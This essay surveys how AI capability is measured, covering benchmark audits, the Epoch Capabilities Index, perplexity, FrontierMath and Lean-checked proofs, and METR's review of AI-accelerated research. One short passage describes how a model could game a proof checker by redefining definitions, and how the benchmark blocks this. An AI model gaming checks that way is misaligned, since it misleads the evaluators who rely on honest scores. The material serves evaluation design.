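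Altered versions of old questions can reveal that a model has learned particular answers. They are most useful when the change affects the answer but not the difficulty, for example a different filename or a different number in a word problem. Testing people on both versions would show whether the difficulty stayed the same.

Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance. DeepSWE runs all 113 tasks four times for each model, which is enough to expose an unusually lucky run but isn't equivalent to testing 452 different tasks. If a model scores 75% and the tasks are a random sample of a much larger set, its score on the larger set could plausibly be about eight points higher or lower, however many times it repeats the same 113.

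Benchmark audits are becoming cheaper because AI systems can do much of the work. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents inspected suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. The AI-assisted review missed some problems, but it alone would have been more than enough to show that the benchmark needed repairs.

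*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail would include the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. Publishing both scores would have exposed the problems with SWE-bench Verified much sooner, because a model that scored higher on the faulty tasks than honest work allowed would have stood out.

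Disclosing the test conditions is easy by comparison, because a developer already knows which harness, prompts, tools and budget it used, how many versions it tested, and whether anyone stepped in to help. Kapoor and colleagues also want evaluators to release the full records of what agents did. With those records, a reader can see whether an agent failed because it couldn't write the program or because it ran out of money while waiting for a reply.

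## Can results on many tests be combined into one verdict?

Using many benchmarks limits the damage from any faulty one, but the results are hard to combine. A plain average favors models tested on easier benchmarks, because 85% on school mathematics raises the average more than 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, even though the lower score is far more impressive. Developers also choose which scores to publish, so the published scores for two models often come from mostly different tests.

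### Tests of different difficulty on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, deals with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. It uses item response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's tasks, but treats a whole benchmark as if it were a single exam question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from a simple picture. A model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, and stays at 0% or 100% if the benchmark is much too hard or too easy for it. The formula that Epoch AI now uses rounds off the corners of that line with a logistic curve:

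expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still behave differently. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual datasets, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08.

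| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains how a test's design produces such differences. A test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models near that level very well, but other models poorly. A test whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers a wider range of models, but its results are noisier because it has fewer questions at each level.

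A score of 59% on WeirdML or 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150, so the index can compare two models that have no test in common. Epoch infers each test's difficulty and slope from models that have taken several of the tests. If the same ten models average 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second must be harder, and a model that has taken only the second should get credit for that.

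The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. In 2026 it also began fitting the formula with Bayesian statistics. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, justifies this change mainly by the better estimates of uncertainty. Each model now gets a range of plausible values as well as a single figure.

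### What goes wrong near the ceiling

To turn a score p into a capability, we invert the logistic curve, which gives ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This quantity rises by 0.04 when a score goes from 50% to 51%, and by 0.70 when it goes from 98% to 99%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, the first improvement adds about 0.2 ECI points and the second adds 3.3, a sixth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the test has 100 questions, each improvement is one more correct answer, which could be a lucky guess.

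Epoch's statistical model allows for this by treating a score near the ceiling as imprecise evidence. Suppose a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%. By Epoch's formula, they then vary by only 2.8 points around an expected score of 98%. But on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, that smaller variation corresponds to a larger uncertainty in ECI, about 7 points compared with 2 in the middle. Epoch also leaves out any AI model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

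These precautions don't help with errors in a test's answer key. The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model will score 100%. If errors limit even a perfect system to 93%, as Lee estimated for MMLU, then on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula would place that system's capability only about 12 points above the test's difficulty. Only harder tests could show how much more capable it was.

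### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and giving each model a single number makes sense only if this is true. In 2023 David Ilić analyzed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that, for a smaller collection of models, one component accounted for about 80% of the variance and three components together accounted for about 97%.

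If ten tests all correlate at 0.8 with one another, the largest component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 82% of the variance. With correlations of 0.4, it would account for 46%, which is closer to what psychologists usually find when they give people intelligence tests. By this measure, language models have a stronger general factor than people do.

That should make us a little suspicious. If we gave children aged 4 to 16 a reading test and a long jump, the best readers would also tend to jump the farthest, because they would be the oldest. The studies of language models similarly mix small, cheap models with large, expensive ones. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 unrelated people would.

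Ilić found a correlation of about 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor, so size alone accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that factor. But size doesn't reflect the amount or quality of the model's training text. Ruan and colleagues found that within families of similarly trained models, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Scale therefore probably explains a good deal of the general factor.

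The factor could still be real, since larger training runs might raise all the scores by producing a general ability. A better test would compare models trained with the same amount of computing power. If those that were better at mathematics were still better at law and at reading maps, scale couldn't be the whole explanation. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and again found a general factor, but they left open whether it reflected intelligence or accumulated achievement.

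A combined score also depends on which tests are included. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling, described the scores of 29 models better than one factor did. In 2025 Epoch AI found a smaller second component in its own data and called it "Claudiness," because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. Those models were better at working as agents than their general level suggested, and worse at vision and mathematics. If Epoch had included more tests of agents and fewer of mathematics, its general factor would have favored Claude. Epoch also warns that a specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

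The bigger problem for a verdict on AGI is that people don't fit on the scale. An ordinary adult finds most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy, which would put her well above GPT-4o, but she would fail nearly all of Humanity's Last Exam and so rank well below any leading model. No single value of C fits both results, so the index can rank models against one another but has no point that corresponds to human level.

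### Does ten points always mean the same amount?

People use the index both to rank models and to measure how fast they are improving. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024. These comparisons require a point to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI states that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

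Gregory Lewis, whose objection to METR's chart came up earlier, argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. His argument is that any measurement involves two steps. We go from a score to what the test measured, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and then to what we care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both steps can be imprecise and still preserve the order of the scores, so a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4. But we can't conclude that the first pupil is 50% better unless each step follows something close to a law of nature.

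The ECI's equal units come from the logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same benchmark scores about as well, but they give somewhat different gaps between models. Lewis admits that this makes little difference to the overall trend. He considers it more important that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

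He then takes METR's time horizons literally as a measure of capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, a few months later, at 719. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale, the same upgrade is only 1.3 doublings, which would be worth six or seven ECI points by the rough conversion rate Epoch gave when it launched the index. Progress looks explosive on the first scale but steady on the second, and the test results can't be used to determine which scale has the right units.

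METR's horizons also sped up in 2024, by 40% according to Epoch, but Lewis suspects that the two measures agree because they share a distortion. Around that time, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separated models more sharply than the old ones and suited the new reasoning models. METR's set likewise combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply, and the trend bends near the point where the two groups of tasks meet. Lewis says this part of his case is much more speculative. A real acceleration in 2024 would not be surprising either, because reasoning models were a new kind of system.

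The argument about units rules out claims such as "this model is twice as capable," "this was the biggest leap yet," and "intelligence is growing exponentially," unless they refer to a particular score. It also weakens the claim that progress is slowing because a curve has flattened. But many useful claims don't depend on equal units. If an open model reaches in October a score that the leading model reached in March, it is seven months behind on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Claims about how much cheaper it has become to reach a given score are also unaffected. Defining AGI by a threshold doesn't require equal units either, though it does require some way to decide where the threshold belongs.

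### Perplexity as a yardstick

A measure that needs no test questions, such as how well a language model predicts text, would avoid arguments about which questions to include. In pretraining, the stage before a model learns to act as an assistant, developers train it to predict the next token in a large amount of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the three tokens that actually came next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each of those tokens, which here is 0.77. Its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, meaning that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

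In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should adopt this as a common measure. He thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He also proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough.

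OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between the first version of ChatGPT and a system that could do original research. No one could have inferred from these numbers alone what the models would become able to do along the way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

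Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan mainly objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to reason at length, write working code and act as agents. Anthropic also has an internal capability index, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists several models' results on both measures.

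| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index, and that gap opened after pretraining, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out. GPT-4.5 is a clearly better predictor than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Lewis complained that our measures preserve only the order of models, but here loss doesn't preserve even the order, if the finished system is what matters. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In the first two and a half of those years, METR's time horizon for the company's best model rose from minutes to hours.

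Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they organize training or format the evaluation. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own code and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

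Some of these objections have more to do with regulation than with measurement, and Pachocki did propose using other measures alongside loss. But there is a simpler reason not to use perplexity as a criterion for general intelligence, which is that a model can predict text better than people do without being generally intelligent. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token of ordinary web text, and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which could barely hold a conversation.

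### An argument from accumulated evidence

Chen and colleagues try to reach a verdict without a common scale. In their *Nature* article, they take general intelligence to require competence across many domains, to a reasonable depth. They argue that it can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They also don't think it requires resembling a human, because an intelligent alien might not.

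Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is roughly what we would expect of someone with basic schooling, such as passing ordinary exams and holding a conversation. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in international competitions, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and speaking many languages. The top tier is making revolutionary discoveries and consistently outperforming the best human experts. They find that current models have reached the lower two tiers. They don't require the top tier for general intelligence, because almost no human reaches it and we still consider other people generally intelligent.

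The last step is an inference to the best explanation. We can't inspect other people's minds, but we attribute intelligence to them because it explains what they do. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines the same way. They acknowledge that nobody can explain in detail how language models acquired these abilities, but they hold that performance should decide whether the models are intelligent.

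Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that the tiers are only as good as the tests in them, many of which lack construct validity, and that the results don't all measure one property. A conversation may measure humanlikeness, an exam may measure knowledge, and an olympiad may measure a skill that developers have trained intensively. Combining these results would not measure general intelligence. However, their main example is out of date. They cite ARC-AGI-2 as a test that resisted memorization and on which AI systems scored in the low single digits, but the best systems now score above 95%.

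The demand that all the tests measure one property is also too strong. A doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever, a rash and a blood test, even though these are different kinds of evidence. Chen and colleagues could defend their tiers in the same way, because varied evidence strengthens an argument to the best explanation. Their argument would then depend on whether something other than general intelligence could explain all the results at once.

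Suppose we start out 10% confident that a system is generally intelligent, and that each of two test results is four times as likely if it is. If the results are independent, the odds go from 1:9 to 16:9, and our confidence rises to 64%. But if the system passed both tests only because its training covered similar material, the second result adds no evidence, and neither would a hundred more tests with the same weakness. The odds then rise only to 4:9, or 31%.

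The evidence now includes unfamiliar games, week-long programming tasks and new mathematics as well as exams, and contamination can't easily explain all of these results. But AI abilities are uneven, so, unlike in a person, success in a higher tier doesn't imply competence in the lower one. An examiner therefore has to check each tier separately, along with abilities that the tiers leave out, such as long-term memory.

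Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way people do. A system could have either without the other. Chen and colleagues argue for human-level intelligence, while the critics cited here care mostly about human-like intelligence and would look for it in how a system is organized.

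Aguilera Briones recalls a similar dispute in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. People largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as AGI. He suggests that "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, like "art" or "democracy," so more test results won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. The tiers are still useful to someone who has already chosen a performance-based definition, because they show which results would count and which a system has yet to achieve.

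## How can people test a system that knows more than they do?

Chen and colleagues reserve their top tier of evidence for revolutionary discoveries and for consistently outperforming the best human experts. An examiner normally writes the questions, finds people to take the same test and marks the answers. All three tasks get harder once the system knows more than the examiner. Students could collect the questions for MMLU, but GPQA needed people with PhDs, and Humanity's Last Exam needed nearly 1,000 specialists, who still got many of the official answers wrong.

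Examiners can better test a system that knows more than they do by asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Mathematics has many questions like this, so most attempts to test AI systems beyond expert level have started there.

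### Problems with known answers

In 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the test. Each problem has one definite answer, often a very large number, so a program can check it and a guess is very unlikely to be right. Tiers 1 to 3 range from difficult undergraduate problems to ones that could take a researcher days. When the original set came out, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of it. Tier 4, added in July 2025, has about 50 research-level problems.

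Human baselines were hard to get even in 2025. Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists. Teams of four or five had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 of the problems. They solved 19% on average and 35% between them. A figure like this would mean little for Tier 4, because each problem suits only a few specialists.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems used for scoring, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated,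 and that Astra had solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved.

Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected set of 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Scores generally rose, but the ranking of models changed little.

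A teacher can settle a dispute over long division by redoing the sum, but if Astra's answer to a research-level problem differs from the answer key, the only person who can quickly check may be the problem's author, who may have made the mistake. The grading software can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found issues with two problems in January 2026, including one issue in the grader, and had to regrade models' earlier answers.

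Another possible concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what contamination would produce. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance.

Someone had to solve each FrontierMath problem before it could go into the test, so a score can't show how far Astra's abilities extend beyond problems people can already solve. Astra's score does show that it can match dozens of specialists on problems from their own fields, which no single mathematician could do.

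### Problems nobody has solved

In early 2026 Epoch AI started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board accepts only those that are at least moderately interesting. Since nobody knows the answers, each problem comes with a verifier, a program written to check proposed solutions.

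One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid with 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search, but a computer can check a proposed solution in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI on its *FrontierMath* page, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

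Scores on such a benchmark are hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest achievable score. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. With 50 problems, that would leave 5 to 20 unsolvable, so a system that solved 30 might have solved every solvable one. Epoch has also removed two problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions.

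It is also hard to judge in advance how important a problem is. The first one AI solved was a conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. Epoch later dropped the problem as not notable enough "in hindsight." The original rating may have been too generous, or the problem may have seemed less impressive once a machine had solved it.

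Epoch AI has also had trouble deciding who deserves credit. When a team working with AI solved a problem about M23, a famous object in algebra, one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch listed the problem as solved by humans, because at the time it credited AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories.

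Announcements of successes also leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost, or how much mathematicians helped. Five announced solutions are much stronger evidence of a system's ability if the company tried six problems than if it tried 600.

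### Proofs that a computer checks

Solving most open problems means proving a general statement, so there is no matrix or other object for a verifier to inspect. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark therefore requires proofs in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. People still have to make sure that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem, but they don't have to read the proof.

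A system could try to cheat by changing the definitions. If it redefined "prime" so that no number was prime, it could "prove" that every prime has any given property. The benchmark's proof checker requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy. It also rejects extra axioms and rechecks the entire proof with the kernel.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and no human help. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

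Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost passed $220,000. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for as little as $47, but it solved problem 1 in only two of four attempts and two other problems in one of three attempts each. It made between two and five attempts at most of the 63 problems it never solved.

Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems at about the same time. The difficulty of the mathematics probably explains part of the gap, since strong mathematicians had already failed at many of the Erdős problems. But translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that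 the written proof could cite. A model with a $300 budget might find the right argument but run out of money before it finished the translation.

Alternatively, people can read the proofs. In the second round of the First Proof project, four AI systems attempted ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and thirty referees marked 39 solutions. Seven of the problems got at least one passing solution. Unlike Lean, referees can recognize a good idea in a flawed proof and judge whether the idea is new. But marking takes a great deal of expert time, and the project would need to repeat it for every new system.

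The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how far computer checking can go. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released the proof that he and Claude had found, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that his own computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

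The proof is correct, but a proof checker can't show who had the ideas. According to Mowshowitz's account of the proof, Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He might have chosen one promising strategy out of dozens, which Claude might never have found alone, or Claude might have found the proof without his suggestions a few days later.

An examiner could distinguish these possibilities by giving the same model other open problems with no hints, then with a general strategy, then with detailed guidance. Doing this with the Riemann hypothesis itself would require a model that had never seen the proof, and such a model becomes harder to find as news of the proof enters training data. Autonomy may matter less than it seems for a test of general intelligence, though, since mathematicians often get ideas from colleagues and people don't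 usually consider them less intelligent for it.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). The examiners would already know the solution, which they wouldn't with an open problem, but the system couldn't have memorized it.

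Much of what Einstein needed was available by 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was drifting slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The test therefore mainly measures the ability to see how to combine these things into a new theory.

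The first difficulty is that there may not be enough text from before 1911 if Hassabis's system needs as much as modern models do. In December 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues described Ranke-4B, a family of language models for historical research, each trained only on text from before a certain year, the earliest being 1913. Each model learned from 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The models are also very small by current standards, with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers can therefore train a model on historical text alone, but if one like these failed to derive general relativity, that would be weak evidence about what today's methods can do.

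Later knowledge can also get into the training data by accident. A scan of an 1890 physics book might include a preface from 1950, or a library might have recorded the wrong date for a journal. One stray page on curved spacetime could spoil the test. Developers also usually use examples written by living people or modern AI systems to train a model to answer questions and reason, and those examples can carry modern ideas even if they never mention Einstein.

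The wording of a test question could reveal too much of the answer. Einstein had to decide that gravity was worth years of his life, but a system asked for a new theory of gravity would not have to choose the problem. Examiners would have to choose between a broad question, such as "What is wrong with physics?", and a much easier one that mentions Mercury's orbit.

If no later knowledge leaked to the system, a success would be very strong evidence of originality, but a failure would be very little evidence about general intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory. Examiners would learn more by testing the system on a hundred discoveries of varying difficulty, each with a suitable cutoff date, and recording how many hints it needed. That would require training many separate models, unless the examiners grouped discoveries from the same years.

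### Measuring effects instead of answers

A hospital can find out whether a drug works by counting how many patients recover, even if no one understands how the drug works. Similarly, evaluators may be able to measure how much difference an AI system makes even if they can't follow its work. METR tried to do this for AI research at Anthropic, where Claude helps build its successors.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a review that METR carried out from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They mainly measured how quickly new models' scores rose on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had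 risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

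Lewis's objection to units applies here too, because "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress now as in 2024. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so this estimate of real effects still depends partly on the kind of test that becomes too easy for strong systems.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. No control group is available to check this estimate, because Anthropic has no counterpart that works without Claude. The report also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

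Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up mainly to AI. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version. Data on public models alone wouldn't settle the matter, because they are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

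Access to the full data can still change an outsider's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up the researchers far more than twofold. Suppose that out of every 100 units of progress, 40 used to come from growth in computing power and 60 from better methods. To get 200 units in the same time while computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to provide 160, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, labor has to increase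 by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra raises her estimate to roughly tenfold because the easiest improvements run out sooner.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labor counts for two-thirds instead of half, the sevenfold figure falls to about 4.4. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed now.

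If researchers using Claude increased their output tenfold, that would show the system is useful on problems they haven't already solved, which an exam with an answer key can't establish. Even an increase that large wouldn't show that Claude is generally intelligent, since a narrow tool can also transform a field.

### What about fields where no one can check?

Systems that prove famous theorems might also be better than people at economic policy, history or deciding which research to fund. There is some reason to expect this, because a long proof, like a long programming task, requires planning and correcting mistakes. But superhuman results in mathematics also depend heavily on checking proofs, which lets developers reward correct work during training and lets users discard failures.

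Suppose a system finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. With 500 independent attempts and a proof checker, it has a more than 99% chance of producing a valid proof, and the only harm from the failed attempts is the money they cost. If the same system gave good advice on monetary policy 1% of the time, its users would have 500 recommendations and no way to pick out the good ones. An examiner should therefore find out how often the system's first answer is right, and whether the system can tell when it is wrong, before treating its record in mathematics as evidence about other fields.

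Another way to study this is to ask questions whose answers will be known later. An examiner could ask a system to predict the results of 200 clinical trials before they finish, and compare its predictions with those of doctors. Suppose models that are better at mathematics were also better at this and at many similar tasks, even among models of similar size and training. Trusting them on questions that never get a clear answer would then be more reasonable. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure." METR's researchers could mark its judgment tasks only because they could still recognize a bad test design.

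Examiners can also look for contradictions in a system's answers. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess program far stronger than any person sometimes gave very different evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. At least one evaluation had to be wrong, even if no human player could say which. The same method would catch an AI policy adviser that changed its recommendation when someone reordered the evidence. Consistency checks can reveal errors but can't show that an answer is right, since a system can be consistently mistaken.

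People can also have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. No text can settle whether a new tax will make people better off in 30 years, so the judge of that debate might choose the more persuasive side.
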